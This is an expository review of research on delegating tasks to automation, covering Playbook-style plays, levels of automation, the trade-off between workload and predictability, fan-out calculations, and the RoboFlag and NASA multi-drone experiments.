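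Delegation can also create new dependencies. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to navigate needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, an operator who gives the automation Full authority over a drone's route may need to know where the drone is to decide how to photograph the target, but Full authority does not require the automation to report the drone's position.

Johnson and colleagues propose that designers start with these relationships. They divide an activity into subtasks and note, for each one, how well each party could perform it and how the others could help. If a robot usually recognises a coffee mug but sometimes fails, they would also consider letting the robot do the recognising with a person's help in doubtful cases, whereas a designer concerned only with allocation would have to choose one or the other. An earlier robot, designed by Terrence Fong, worked somewhat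 like this. It asked a person questions such as "Are these rocks?" and made its own decision if no answer came in time. Fong's scheme fits awkwardly into Miller's seven levels, since the person is helping the robot identify what it sees instead of judging its plan.

Such help requires each party to be able to see the other's relevant status, predict what it will do, and influence it. Johnson and colleagues call these requirements observability, predictability and directability. They illustrated their design method with their entry in a DARPA virtual robotics contest. Such a contest ranks whole systems, so even a strong result would be weak evidence that the method made the difference.

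Defenders of delegation can answer that a good supervisor stays informed about a task after delegating it. Miller's scheme requires subordinates to report when they cannot complete a task with the resources they have, and several of his levels include reporting or advice. Miller (2014) also argued in *Delegation and transparency* that automation cannot save people mental effort if they must know everything it is doing and why. He proposed using the delegation to decide what the automation should report. For example, an operator who asks for photographs by noon should hear if the aircraft will be late.

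Johnson and colleagues agree that too much information can be as harmful as too little. They still disagree with Miller over how designers decide what each party should report. Miller's approach handles the late aircraft easily, because the operator specified a deadline. It is less clear how his approach would handle the remark about rain, which may matter to the operator even though nobody asked about the weather. A designer would have to anticipate that need, as Johnson and colleagues recommend. The two approaches are compatible, but analysing a task's interdependences takes more work than setting its level of authority.

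### A naval test of mixed delegation

In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried different amounts of delegation for a fleet of uncrewed boats. They started with an eight-level NASA scale that assigns separate roles for observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and built one interface for level 4, "task delegation", and another for level 6, "goal delegation". At level 4 the automation proposes tasks and the person selects one, but if the person takes too long, the automation proceeds with its own choice. At level 6 the person sets goals, and the automation chooses and starts the best action before the person can intervene.

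Two naval experts used both interfaces in a scenario that moved from low urgency to an acute threat. They had no clear preference and saw strengths in each for different situations. The researchers then built a mixed version in which the automation gathers and interprets information largely by itself, but the person can still inspect the unfiltered data. The automation ranks possible actions and explains its reasoning, and the person can add other actions or overrule the ranking. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself and requests approval for actions that are dangerous or could escalate the situation.

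Two more experts tried this version. According to van Tuijn and colleagues, the evaluations confirmed that the preferred level depends on the situation and the stage of the decision. They acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated the claimed advantages of the mixed pattern, such as lower workload. The study had only four experts and reported no measure of how well they performed, so it supports mixed delegation only as a design worth testing further.

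The researchers also did not build an interface for Level 5 on their scale, "play delegation", which is the level closest to play-based delegation. Even at that level, the automation would choose a play to suit the operator's goals and constraints, whereas a Playbook operator normally calls the play.

The mixed version shows how a level of authority can change when a design is worked out in detail. Its general description says that safety-critical actions need human approval, but its interaction design also lets the system carry them out when a visible countdown expires. Under Miller's definitions, acting on the countdown is Override authority, which would break a rule that a person must approve every weapons release. Van Tuijn and colleagues list a related drawback of their pattern, that operators may misunderstand who is in control when a system has several modes.

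## What does an operator give up by delegating?

An operator who delegates gives up some knowledge of what the automation will do next. Miller and Parasuraman argued that, for a given level of competency (how well the person and machine do the job together), the operator's workload trades off against unpredictability. Letting the automation make more decisions lowers the workload but makes those decisions harder to anticipate, and taking decisions back does the reverse.

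In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo apply this argument to the choice between adaptive and adaptable automation. Adaptive automation is less predictable for the operator, while adaptable automation requires more effort.

The trade-off matters little for simple functions. An autopilot holding an altitude makes many small corrections that the pilot doesn't foresee, but the pilot loses nothing because the result is the same each time. The trade-off matters when the automation chooses between options that differ in ways the operator cares about, such as two routes, one of which passes an enemy radar.

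Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that operators who receive ready-made recommendations may also stop looking for options that the software has not listed. A plain list of options, like the one in Rovira's battlefield experiment, carries less of this risk because the operator still has to weigh them.

### Three ways to photograph a bridge

Suppose an operator needs pictures of a bridge by noon. An operator who flies the drone by hand picks the aircraft, steers it and aims the camera. The drone does only what the operator orders, but the operator can do little else during the flight, and quality drops when other work interrupts. In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) found that a higher workload worsened the performance of simulated robots that people steered, but not of robots that received a general destination and found their own way there.

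The operator could instead call "Overfly Target" and name the bridge in seconds, then turn to something else. The planner might then use a drone that the operator was saving for another job, or arrive from the south when the damage is on the north side. Neither choice would be an error, because both fall within the play. Miller compares delegation to a contract in which the supervisor agrees not to blame a subordinate who stays within the space delegated to them.

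Between these extremes, the operator can call the play and add "approach from the north", or ask to see the route before launch. According to Miller, giving detailed instructions takes longer than calling a play, and reviewing or negotiating a plan takes longer still. In return, the operator better understands what the automation will do, and the final plan may be better. An approval step brings this benefit only if the operator reads the plan. An operator who clicks "accept" without reading it saves time but will be as surprised by what the automation does as if there had been no approval step.

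The trade-off is stated for a given level of competency, so an operator can also avoid it by accepting a lower level. An operator who photographs one bridge instead of three has less to do and less to keep track of.

The timing of the work matters as well as the amount. In 1988, Earl Wiener described "clumsy" automation, which adds work when people are already busy. For example, if air traffic control changes the runway in the last minutes of a descent, the crew must reprogram the flight management system while preparing to land. A request to approve a drone's route can also come when the operator is busy.

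People also differ in what they prefer to give up. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of US Air Force simulator experiments, one of which let participants set the level of automation for analysing images. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, which required a response only to veto a recommendation. Less extraverted ones chose a medium level, at which the software waited for their consent.

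### What can loosen the trade-off?

More capable automation needs fewer corrections, so it can save work without adding surprises. But people give a more capable planner broader tasks, and it then makes more decisions that they have to anticipate. People also watch automation less closely when it is reliable. In one experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants using highly automated routing missed a faulty route that followed a series of good ones. The planner's reliability mattered less for participants who did more of the routing themselves.

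A shared vocabulary lets a short command convey a lot about what will happen and helps the supervisor decide what can be ignored afterwards. Miller gives the example of an anaesthetist supervising several subordinates, who reviews their initial plans, hears periodic updates and expects an interruption only when something departs significantly from plan. The supervisor and subordinates still rely on unspoken assumptions, which Miller calls the backplane. He writes that delegation is "not a panacea", because in any moderately complex system explicit instructions and background assumptions can combine to produce unexpected results. He wants the software to warn a pilot before starting a play that would run the aircraft down to its fuel reserve. Such warnings prevent some surprises but give the pilot one more message to read.

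Training and preparation help because a supervisor who has worked with a subordinate for some time can better predict its behavior. Users can also do some of the work at a quieter time by setting the conditions for automation before a mission, as they could with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an aid for US Army helicopter crews. However, a crew can only prepare for situations that somebody anticipated.

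Operators may also perform better when related tasks have similar levels of automation. Ruff and Calhoun report an experiment in which participants first assigned new tasks to drones and then rerouted the drones. They finished both jobs faster when the two had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Because the participants had reported fairly low workload, the researchers repeated the experiment with more and harder tasks, and performance was again better with similar levels. They attributed the difference to mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about how the automation is set. Miller's scheme of authority may be prone to such errors, because it allows a different level for each subtask of one play and so gives the operator more settings to remember.

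None of these remedies removes the trade-off, because the operator still has to spend some attention to know what the automation will do.

### How many vehicles can one person serve?

Robotics researchers approach the same problem by counting vehicles. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define *neglect time* as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. *Interaction time* is the expected time a person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to peak performance. *Fan-out* is the largest number of robots one person can manage:

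fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If three interactions fit into one robot's neglect time, the person can serve three other robots before returning to the first, so the fan-out is four.

Each term in Miller and Parasuraman's trade-off has a rough counterpart here. Interaction time measures part of the workload. The performance threshold corresponds to competency, and raising it shortens the neglect time because the robot falls below a high standard sooner. Unpredictability has no term of its own, but it also shortens the neglect time, because an operator who cannot tell what a robot will do has to look at it more often.

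Neglect time also depends on the surroundings, and is longer in an open area than in a cluttered building. Crandall and colleagues also allow for the time an operator needs to work out what a robot has been doing. Performance may keep falling during that time, so the operator must return before the robot reaches the threshold. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. One robot that needs help every minute can make a team unmanageable even if the rest could run unattended for an hour. A NASA ground operator could follow 30 airliners largely because each had a pilot on board.

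The formula gives an upper bound and assumes that the robots are identical and independent. Plays often break the independence assumption, since their purpose is to coordinate vehicles. In a game that Goodrich and colleagues devised, three robots had to tag three opponents, and a tag counted only when two robots were close to the opponent at once, so one robot could follow an opponent successfully and still not get a tag. A play can also let a person manage more vehicles than the formula's upper bound, because a single command may set a whole team moving.

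Operators may also change how they work. Goodrich and colleagues used measurements of single robots to predict how quickly 23 people would complete a task with three robots, assuming that each person would attend to the robots in turn. In the most complex environment, people steering at least two robots by hand did better than predicted. They had spread the robots out and guided whichever was near a goal, ignoring goals far from any robot, instead of assigning each robot to one goal. The researchers compared this to a zone defence and regarded it as a simple form of play-based management.

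### When checking cancels the gain

We can use fan-out to calculate when a play stops saving time. In a hypothetical case, each drone can fly for six minutes before it needs attention. Entering a route by hand takes the operator two minutes, and the route needs no checking afterwards. Calling a play takes ten seconds, but the operator then inspects the planner's route.

| Method | Command | Checking | Neglect time | Fan-out |
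|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route entered by hand | 120 s | 0 s | 360 s | 4 |
| Play, quick check | 10 s | 50 s | 360 s | 7 |
| Play, careful check | 10 s | 110 s | 360 s | 4 |
| Play, very thorough check | 10 s | 170 s | 360 s | 3 |
| Play, quick check, drone needs attention sooner | 10 s | 50 s | 180 s | 4 |

The play saves 110 seconds on the command, so its advantage is gone once checking takes 110 seconds. The last row shows that the advantage can also disappear when the check is quick. If the operator trusts the drone less on a route somebody else planned, and looks at it every three minutes instead of every six, the fan-out falls back to four.

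Wrong plans have a similar effect. Suppose the quick check always catches a bad route, and the operator enters a new one by hand in two minutes. If one plan in five is bad, the average interaction takes 60 + 0.2 × 120 = 84 seconds, which gives a fan-out of about 5.3, or five whole drones. If half the plans are bad, the average is 120 seconds, and the play saves no time over entering every route by hand.

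An operator who never checked the routes would appear to have a fan-out of 37. That figure depends on neglect time staying at six minutes, but neglect time would change if some of the unchecked routes were wrong.

The Air Force experiments support the idea that checking automation can take more time than the automation saves. In the first, participants routed one or three simulated drones with three levels of automation, and they took longer when automation was high because they had to verify the imperfect software. Ruff and Calhoun concluded that the interface had to communicate the automation's reasons efficiently. A shorter command would not have solved that problem. In another experiment in the series, people drew a drone's future path with the stick and throttle, usually in less than a minute. Compared with the estimated time to fly such paths, this suggested a 90 percent saving in the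 operator's attention, but the comparison does not include time spent watching whether the drone follows the path safely.

### A law or a rule of thumb?

Testing the trade-off would require measuring unpredictability, which researchers seldom do. The National Academies describe research on levels of automation as concerned with workload, situation awareness and performance. Situation awareness overlaps with predictability because it includes anticipating what will happen next. But an operator may know the position of every enemy unit without knowing which drone the software will move.

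In Parasuraman's experiment with a drone and a ground vehicle, software took over target identification for people who were missing changes on a map. The researchers also interrupted participants with yes-or-no questions about the situation, and adaptive automation showed the same advantage there as on the map task. The questions tested whether people perceived and understood the situation, such as the relative threat from enemy units, but not whether they knew what the software would do next. Awareness of the battlefield could therefore have improved while the automation became harder to predict.

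Researchers could directly measure how well an operator predicts the automation by pausing a simulation, asking what the automation will do next, and comparing the answer with what it does. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) went part of the way in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, which studied predictability and accuracy as separate factors. Making the interface more predictable or more accurate greatly increased users' satisfaction, and greater accuracy also improved their performance. However, they studied software that rearranges its own controls, which is a much smaller matter than a drone choosing a route.

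The closest comparison among the Air Force experiments was between adaptable and adaptive automation. Participants who set the level of automation themselves were slightly better at noticing changes and slightly slower at analysing images. This fits the trade-off, since choosing takes time and may keep people more alert. But both differences were small, and neither shows how well participants could predict the automation.

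Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that users might be unable to predict adaptive systems. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo acknowledge that this could impair situation awareness. They note that several simulation studies found otherwise, but caution that practice may differ. Jessica Johnson (2025) cites laboratory work in which intermediate and adaptive automation improved performance and supported awareness compared with both fully manual and fully automatic control. In a study of 16 people, Goodrich and colleagues found that participants were slower to deal with a stopped robot when it had been following waypoints than when they had been steering it. Adding an alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference without reducing the robot's autonomy.

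The trade-off is not an established law, because nobody has shown how much predictability an operator loses for each reduction in workload when the automation and performance are held constant. A defender can reasonably reply that these designs had better tools or replaced wasteful systems, but the same reply could explain away almost any unfavourable result. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning raise similar doubts about the wider family of models, questioning whether levels of automation predict human performance well and whether the existing data can support design decisions for complex workplaces.

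The trade-off is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how a design will perform. If a new play cuts an operator's workload, the designers should test whether the operator can still say where the aircraft will go next.

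## What did the RoboFlag experiments find?

Researchers used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag, to make some of their first measurements of whether plays help one person command a team of robots. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) describes three experiments and a computer model of the operator. In the experiments, each participant supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, waypoints or both. Participants did best when they could use both, although their workload rose slightly. Flexible interfaces outperformed restricted ones with four robots but not with eight.

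### How the game works

Campbell, D'Andrea and colleagues, in *Experimental Demonstrations of Semi-Autonomous Control*, describe RoboFlag, a Cornell University testbed, as a real-time simulation of capture the flag using robots. Each team defends a flag in its own half of the field. To score, a robot must take the opponents' flag from the other half and bring it home. Each robot has a limited field of view and can travel only 30 metres before refuelling. The operator must attack and defend at the same time with incomplete information.

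With waypoint control, the operator selects a robot and picks its destination. The operator can instead call a play. *Enhancing RoboFlag Users' Situational Awareness*, by Shankar, Jin and colleagues, describes several of these plays. In "Patrol", a robot guards the centre line. In "Chaser", it looks for the nearest opponents and pursues them, and in "Guard Position", it protects a chosen spot. "Circle Offense" and "Decoy and Attack" are attempts to capture the opponents' flag.

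These plays are much simpler than Airfield Denial. The operator chooses a play and the robots to run it, but has no ingress to tailor or optional subtasks to consider. Parasuraman and colleagues called their interface a simple form of Playbook. The experiments therefore test whether people benefit from having short commands alongside detailed ones, but they do not test the planning software of a full Playbook.

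### Plays, waypoints or both

In the first experiment, operators could not predict whether the opposing team would attack or defend. Parasuraman and colleagues found that the delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened the missions under this uncertainty. An operator who discovers that the opponents are attacking can call a defensive play at once, whereas an operator with only waypoints has to work out a position for each defender during the attack.

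The second experiment showed the value of keeping manual control. Operators performed better with both plays and waypoints than with a less flexible interface. Suppose three robots are patrolling the centre line and one opponent gets past them. An operator with both kinds of control can send the nearest robot to cut it off and leave the other two on patrol. With plays alone, the operator can intercept the opponent only if an available play sends a robot to the right place.

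Participants also reported a small increase in workload when they had both options. This agrees with the trade-off between workload, unpredictability and competency, since they gained performance and some control over the details by doing a little more work. The increase may have been small because operators could leave most of the team running plays and use waypoints to steer a robot only when it mattered.

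### Eight ways to give orders

The third experiment varied the two kinds of flexibility separately. Furukawa, who took part in the study, describes the design in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*. One kind of flexibility was the level of abstraction. At the lowest level, operators set waypoints. The middle level had three plays: circle defense, circle offense and patrol border. The top level had "superplays", which combined several plays for a group of robots and came in offensive, defensive and mixed versions.

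The other dimension was the level of aggregation. Some interfaces sent each order to one robot, some to the whole team, and some to any number of robots the operator selected. The researchers built eight of the possible combinations.

| Type of order | One robot at a time | Whole team at once | Operator selects the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints only | Restricted | Restricted | Flexible |
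| Plays only | Restricted | Not tested | Flexible |
| Superplays only | Not tested | Restricted | Flexible |
| Any of the three | Not tested | Not tested | Flexible in both dimensions |

Participants performed better on the flexible interfaces with four robots a side, but not with eight. Furukawa describes the benefit with eight as "somewhat reduced" in one passage and "eliminated" in another, so it is safer to conclude that a clear advantage became too small to rely on than that it disappeared.

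Three of the four flexible interfaces let the operator choose only how many robots to command. Only the last offered a choice between plays and waypoints. The comparison therefore mostly tested aggregation, and provides less evidence about the freedom to move between short and detailed commands. Some of the restricted interfaces were also very limited. If every waypoint order goes to the whole team, the operator cannot easily leave one robot guarding the flag while the others attack. Removing this limitation may account for part of the advantage with four robots.

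The advantage disappeared even though the most flexible interface allowed every order that the restricted ones did. An operator with unlimited time could have ignored the extra options and done no worse. But considering the options takes time in a fast game, and an operator with eight robots has less time for each one.

Workload ratings support part of this explanation. Participants rated their workload significantly higher with eight robots than with four, and the effect of team size depended on the interface. They also reported more workload with waypoints alone than with automated plays, whether they commanded one robot, a selected group or the whole team, so flexibility did not always mean more work.

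Going from four robots to eight also doubled the number of opponents, so the experiment could not separate the burden of supervising a larger team from the difficulty of facing more opponents. A follow-up with 12 paid participants gave the operator either more or fewer robots than the simulated adversary, and either a flexible or a restricted interface. Both factors affected how successfully the operator and robots worked together. The researchers again saw the execution delays that earlier work had linked to brittle automation. With only 12 people, the experiment could detect large differences but was a poor basis for estimating how many robots one person can manage.

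### A simulated operator

Furukawa and his colleagues suspected that, with eight robots, the extra choices added enough work to cancel the benefit. To examine this, Furukawa modelled the operator's work as a network of small mental tasks. The simulated operator recognises the state of the game, decides what to order, and gives the order. On the most flexible interface, the operator decides whether to use a waypoint, a play or a superplay, and then how many robots should receive the order.

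The program draws each task's duration at random from a bell-shaped distribution. Each task also puts a load on some of five mental resources: vision, hearing, thought, movement and speech. The program adds up the load over 60 simulated seconds. For example, using invented numbers, if reading the field has a load of 5 for two seconds and clicking a button has a load of 3 for one second, the total is 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 13. Furukawa ran the model 1,000 times for each interface and team size and averaged the results, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

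Two assumptions determined most of the differences between interfaces. Furukawa assumed that deciding takes longer when there are more options. He also set a probability that the operator would have to step in and correct the robots. For interfaces with selectable groups and four robots, this was 20 percent with waypoints, 10 percent with plays and 5 percent with superplays. For eight robots he doubled each figure. He first made the probabilities a quarter lower for interfaces that commanded the whole team. (His table gives 0.75 for superplays by a whole team of eight, which breaks the pattern and is probably a misprint for 0.075.)

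Simulated workload was higher with eight robots than with four, and usually higher with waypoints than with plays. It was also high on the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots. Parasuraman and colleagues reported that these results closely paralleled the changes in workload they had measured in people.

The model fit poorly for the interfaces that commanded the whole team, giving much lower workloads than participants had reported. The match improved when Furukawa reran those cases with the higher probabilities from the selectable interfaces. He took this to suggest that the need to step in may not depend on how many robots receive an order. That is a reasonable inference, but he adjusted the model after comparing it with the ratings, so the improved match is not an independent test.

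The agreement is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because the main results follow from the model's assumptions. Furukawa specified that more robots need more corrections and that more options take longer to consider, so the model was bound to produce extra work in both cases. The highly statistically significant difference between four and eight robots across 16,000 simulated runs adds little, because a modeller can make almost any difference significant by running the program more times.

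The model shows that these two factors are enough to produce roughly the observed pattern of workload. It does not simulate winning or losing the game, so it cannot show that workload made the performance benefit disappear. Furukawa acknowledged that the model's fidelity was not high and recommended the method for preliminary interface design.

### The cost of switching

Operators take extra time to adjust when they change from one kind of action to another. Psychologists call this extra time a *switch cost* and measure it by comparing how quickly people repeat a task with how quickly they begin a different one. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) named long switching times and increased or unbalanced workload as possible drawbacks of delegation interfaces.

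In *Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (2010), participants supervised four or eight semi-autonomous robots in a capture-the-flag game. They were faster when they repeated a task than when they chose to switch to another. Switching took longer when the robots were highly automated. The number of robots did not affect the extra time that switching took.

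Higher automation thus saved the operator work within a task but made switching to a different task slower. The experiment did not establish why. One plausible reason is that a highly automated robot does more between orders, so the operator has to work out what it is doing before redirecting it. Participants also chose when to switch, and they may have tended to do so at difficult moments, when the game had changed unexpectedly. Some of the delay would then come from the situation rather than the switching.

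The fan-out formula shows why a few seconds matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot can run for 60 seconds before it needs attention, and that a waypoint order takes 20 seconds and a play takes 10. If switching takes no time, the operator can manage 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4 robots with waypoints and 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7 with plays. Now suppose that each interaction also requires a switch, which takes two seconds with waypoints and eight with the more automated plays.

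| Type of order | Giving the order | Switching | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 20 s | 2 s | 3.7 |
| Play | 10 s | 8 s | 4.3 |

The play is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from three robots to less than one. A designer who timed only the commands would miss most of this loss.

Team size did not affect how long each switch took, so slower switching probably does not explain why the benefit disappeared with eight robots. Operators with more robots may still switch more often, which would increase the total time spent switching. Neither experiment settles this, because one compared levels of automation and the other compared flexible interfaces with restricted ones.

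Researchers would also need to measure switches between running plays and steering by hand, which matter most for a Playbook. The 2010 experiment recorded switches between different actions in the game, which may affect performance differently. On a flexible interface, an operator who steers one robot for ten seconds also has to find out how the other robots' plays have progressed in the meantime.

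### What a badly arranged menu costs

The standard RoboFlag interface, version 2.0, displayed its play buttons in no particular order, beside game-settings buttons that operators seldom needed. *Comparing the Usability of RoboFlag Interface Alternatives*, by Shankar, Jin and colleagues at Vanderbilt University, compared this interface with two redesigns.

The first redesign sorted the plays into offence, defence and general commands, and put the settings behind a single button. The second kept those changes and moved information about the robots onto the field. A robot's shape showed whether it was attacking or defending, and its colour changed from green to orange to red as its fuel ran down. The researchers also limited the status panel to the selected robots.

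The 24 participants, most of whom had never used robots, watched a two- to three-minute demonstration and trained for ten minutes on the original interface. They then played two 7.5-minute games with each redesign. They rated each interface on scales from 1 to 7, with higher numbers better except for demand on attention.

| Rating | Original | Grouped plays | Grouped plays and robot status on the field |
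|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing a play | 2.75 | 6.33 | 6.54 |
| Adequacy of the number of plays | 4.00 | 6.33 | 6.63 |
| Ease of use | 3.17 | 5.38 | 5.67 |
| Understanding of the situation | 2.67 | 5.46 | 5.58 |
| Demand on attention | 5.21 | 3.75 | 3.50 |

All three interfaces had the same plays, but participants thought the number of plays was more adequate when the buttons were grouped. A disorganised menu may make people feel that a play is missing when they have not found it. A Playbook operator might then steer by hand or call a less suitable play even though the library has a better one.

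The two redesigns did not differ significantly in how easily people could choose a play, which is to be expected because their menus were the same. Adding status information to the field also brought no significant improvement in situation awareness over grouping the plays. Shankar and colleagues measured awareness with a questionnaire that asks about the demand on a person's attention, the attention the person has available (the "supply") and the person's understanding. The combined scores in their results match this formula:

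situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The original interface had an average supply of 3.25, giving a score of 2.67 − (5.21 − 3.25) = 0.71. The score rose to 6.83 with grouped plays and to 7.54 with the status information added. The researchers cautioned that the experiment lacked the statistical power to separate the effect of easier menus from that of the other changes.

This method also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the menu. Everyone used the original interface first, while still learning the game, and Shankar and colleagues acknowledged that this may have skewed the results. One rating suggests it did, because participants judged the arrangement of the status panel more logical in the first redesign (5.37) than in the original (4.71), even though the panel had not changed.

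That unexplained rise of 0.66 is less than a fifth of the improvement in ease of choosing a play. Ratings of the panel's helpfulness and of the information in it did not change significantly, so participants were not simply rating the newer interfaces higher on everything. But practice probably helps people find plays more than it helps them read a panel, so the panel ratings don't show how large the practice effect was. Giving some participants a redesigned interface first would have helped to separate the effect of practice from that of the redesign.

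The researchers recorded no game scores. They observed that participants seemed to perform better with the redesigns, but did not measure how much time or how many flags participants lost because of the original menu. The questionnaire also measures how aware people feel, which can differ from what they know. An earlier RoboFlag study by Parasuraman, Galster and Miller, which varied the opponents' style of play and the uncertainty of the environment, used the same kind of questionnaire and found no significant differences in overall awareness.

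### From the game to real vehicles

RoboFlag is well suited to comparing interfaces because researchers can give each one the same robots and opponents. According to Shankar and colleagues, it can also simulate uncertainties such as incomplete information, communication delays and intelligent adversaries. A result such as "plays and waypoints together beat either alone" is therefore worth testing elsewhere. Specific numbers, such as four or eight robots, are much less likely to carry over because they depend on the speed of this game and the behaviour of these robots.

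Flexible interfaces may work better in regular use than in tests with novices. Someone with ten minutes of training has to think about which play to call, while a trained operator may know immediately. If practice shortens those decisions, the benefit that disappeared at eight robots might return, or even last until ten or twelve. An experiment that followed the same people over several weeks could test this.

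Other features of the game probably make delegation look better. The eight-interface experiment had only three plays and three superplays, so operators never had to search a large library or tailor a complicated plan. A bad call could lose a game but not destroy an aircraft or kill anyone, so participants had little reason to check what the robots were about to do. With real vehicles, checking could use up much of the time that a short command saves.

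RoboFlag players also had no job besides the game. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* reports early results from US Army research on soldiers who would operate robots alongside other duties. Tasks such as using the radio and watching their surroundings severely limited their ability to supervise even one unmanned vehicle. An interface that lets someone manage four robots in a laboratory could therefore fail with one robot if the operator is also part of a tank crew.

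Freedy and colleagues, including Parasuraman, wrote that the capture-the-flag results had only partially validated delegation interfaces, and on a relatively simple task. They wanted tests in realistic military scenarios before designers applied the idea to battlefield systems. In their proposed scenario, one operator would use two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter to clear a road of bombs ahead of a convoy, while dealing with obstacles, lost communications and mechanical failures.

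## Do plays help one person control several unmanned vehicles on realistic missions?

In simulated military missions, plays have let operators act faster than they could with more detailed controls. The evidence that operators also accomplish more overall is weaker. After the RoboFlag experiments, researchers in the United States and Germany tried plays and similar methods on tasks such as finding vehicles in a city, defending a base and attacking air defences.

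### One operator and several aircraft

*M:N Operations NASA/Uber Collaboration*, a workshop presentation by Shively and Sadler, summarises a simulation that compared three ways of controlling several unmanned aircraft. This is probably the simulation that Lisa Fern and Jay Shively published in 2009 as *A Comparison of Varying Levels of Automation on the Supervisory Control of Multiple UASs*. The three modes differ most clearly when the operator attacks a target, because one aircraft has to mark the target with a laser while another fires the missile.

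| Mode | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Tools | Arm the laser, mark the target, send its coordinates to the armed aircraft, switch to that aircraft, arm the missile, fire |
| Scripts | Select the "Lase" script, switch aircraft, arm the weapons, fire |
| Plays | Select the "Prosecute Target" play, fire |

With plays, participants reacted fastest when acquiring and attacking targets, scored the most correct hits on a secondary task, and rated their workload lowest.

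The faster reactions are unsurprising, since the play replaced six actions with two. The comparison with scripts is more informative because scripts were also automated. In the example, the operator using a script still had to switch from the first aircraft to the second, while the play covered both. Plays may therefore help most with coordinating vehicles, but the play also needed fewer steps than the script, and the experiment could not separate the two explanations. Shively and Sadler do not state how many people took part, so it is hard to judge how reliable the differences are.

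### Two operators sharing a pool of aircraft

*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) describes a related experiment in much more detail. Six pairs of young men, all regular video-game players without military or piloting experience, shared either three or five simulated aircraft. One partner watched a building entrance in a city and the other watched a suburban road. Each could ask the other to hand over an aircraft.

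Their most important job was to attack "high-value targets", military vehicles on which a gun suddenly appeared. Before firing, they had to confirm the target with a second aircraft's camera. They also had to track other military vehicles, mark civilian ones as friendly and answer chat messages. A correct attack earned them 50 points, and attacking the wrong vehicle lost them 100.

Each participant worked in three modes. In manual mode, they set waypoints and aimed every camera themselves. The "tools" mode added three camera aids, which showed where each aircraft's camera was pointing, kept the same patch of ground in view, or linked several cameras to one point. The third mode had three plays: Surveillance, Route Recon and Prosecute Target. Prosecute Target locked the cameras on the target and put a laser and a weapon on standby, but the participant still had to engage the laser and fire.

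| Measure | Manual | Tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in attacking high-value targets | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack one in the city | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Accuracy in marking civilian vehicles | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28 s | 32 s | 24 s |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Plays had the highest overall score, but the difference from manual control was not statistically significant. Plays were significantly better than manual control at marking civilian vehicles. They also halved the time needed to attack a target in the city, but the overall score did not count speed.

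Delegation may not explain the faster attacks, because operators were just as fast with the camera tools. Fern and colleagues think operators were slower in manual mode because they had to find the target again with the second aircraft among tall buildings and other traffic. Both the plays and the tools could pass on the target's location from the first camera. On the suburban road, times were about the same in all three modes.

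The clearest advantage of plays over tools was accuracy. Fern and colleagues suggest that participants could see at once what each play was for, but had to work out when a camera aid would be useful. Two practice runs per mode may not have been enough to learn this. Plays that match the tasks this closely will perform well in an experiment, but the researchers warned that the benefit might not carry over to missions where the tasks keep changing.

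Participants rated their workload at about the middle of the scale in all three modes. Fern and colleagues argue that plays still freed some attention, because participants using them marked civilian vehicles better and replied to chat messages faster. But the evidence is mixed, since participants using plays also answered a little over half a message fewer, out of six per run, than those in manual mode. The researchers took this as a possible sign of "tunneling", in which people concentrate on one part of the display and miss the rest.

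Using five aircraft instead of three raised the overall score from 55 to 62 percent, and the effect did not depend on the mode. This is not comparable with the RoboFlag result for larger teams, because here the number of vehicles to find did not grow with the number of aircraft, so the extra aircraft were only extra help, and two people shared them. Partners also affected each other's results, so the study is closer to one of six teams than one of twelve independent people.

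### Live vehicles and larger numbers

NASA and its partners also tried plays with real vehicles. In April 2009, at Fort Ord in California, an operator controlled a live Yamaha RMAX unmanned helicopter, a live ground robot and two virtual aircraft in an urban combat scenario. The two real vehicles coordinated to drop a load slung under the helicopter. Shively and Sadler list reduced workload and high situation awareness among the features of this demonstration, but report no measurements of either.

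A test at Fort Hunter Liggett in May 2011 used the RMAX, a Boeing ScanEagle drone and two more virtual aircraft. It focused on plays for scouting a route, supporting a convoy and helping troops under fire. In an example Shively and Sadler give of the last play, a single call sends one aircraft to watch over the troops and look for a way out, another to provide a wider view, and a third to deliver medical supplies. The 2011 test was meant to collect data on performance and workload, but the presentation describes only its aims, not its results. Together the two events are evidence that plays can direct real machines, but they provide little evidence about whether plays do so better than other controls.

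Shively and Sadler relate the number of aircraft one person can handle to the quantities that determine fan-out. They expect plays to shorten the time an operator needs to spend on each aircraft. Better automation, and advance agreements about what it may do by itself, should lengthen the time each aircraft can go without attention.

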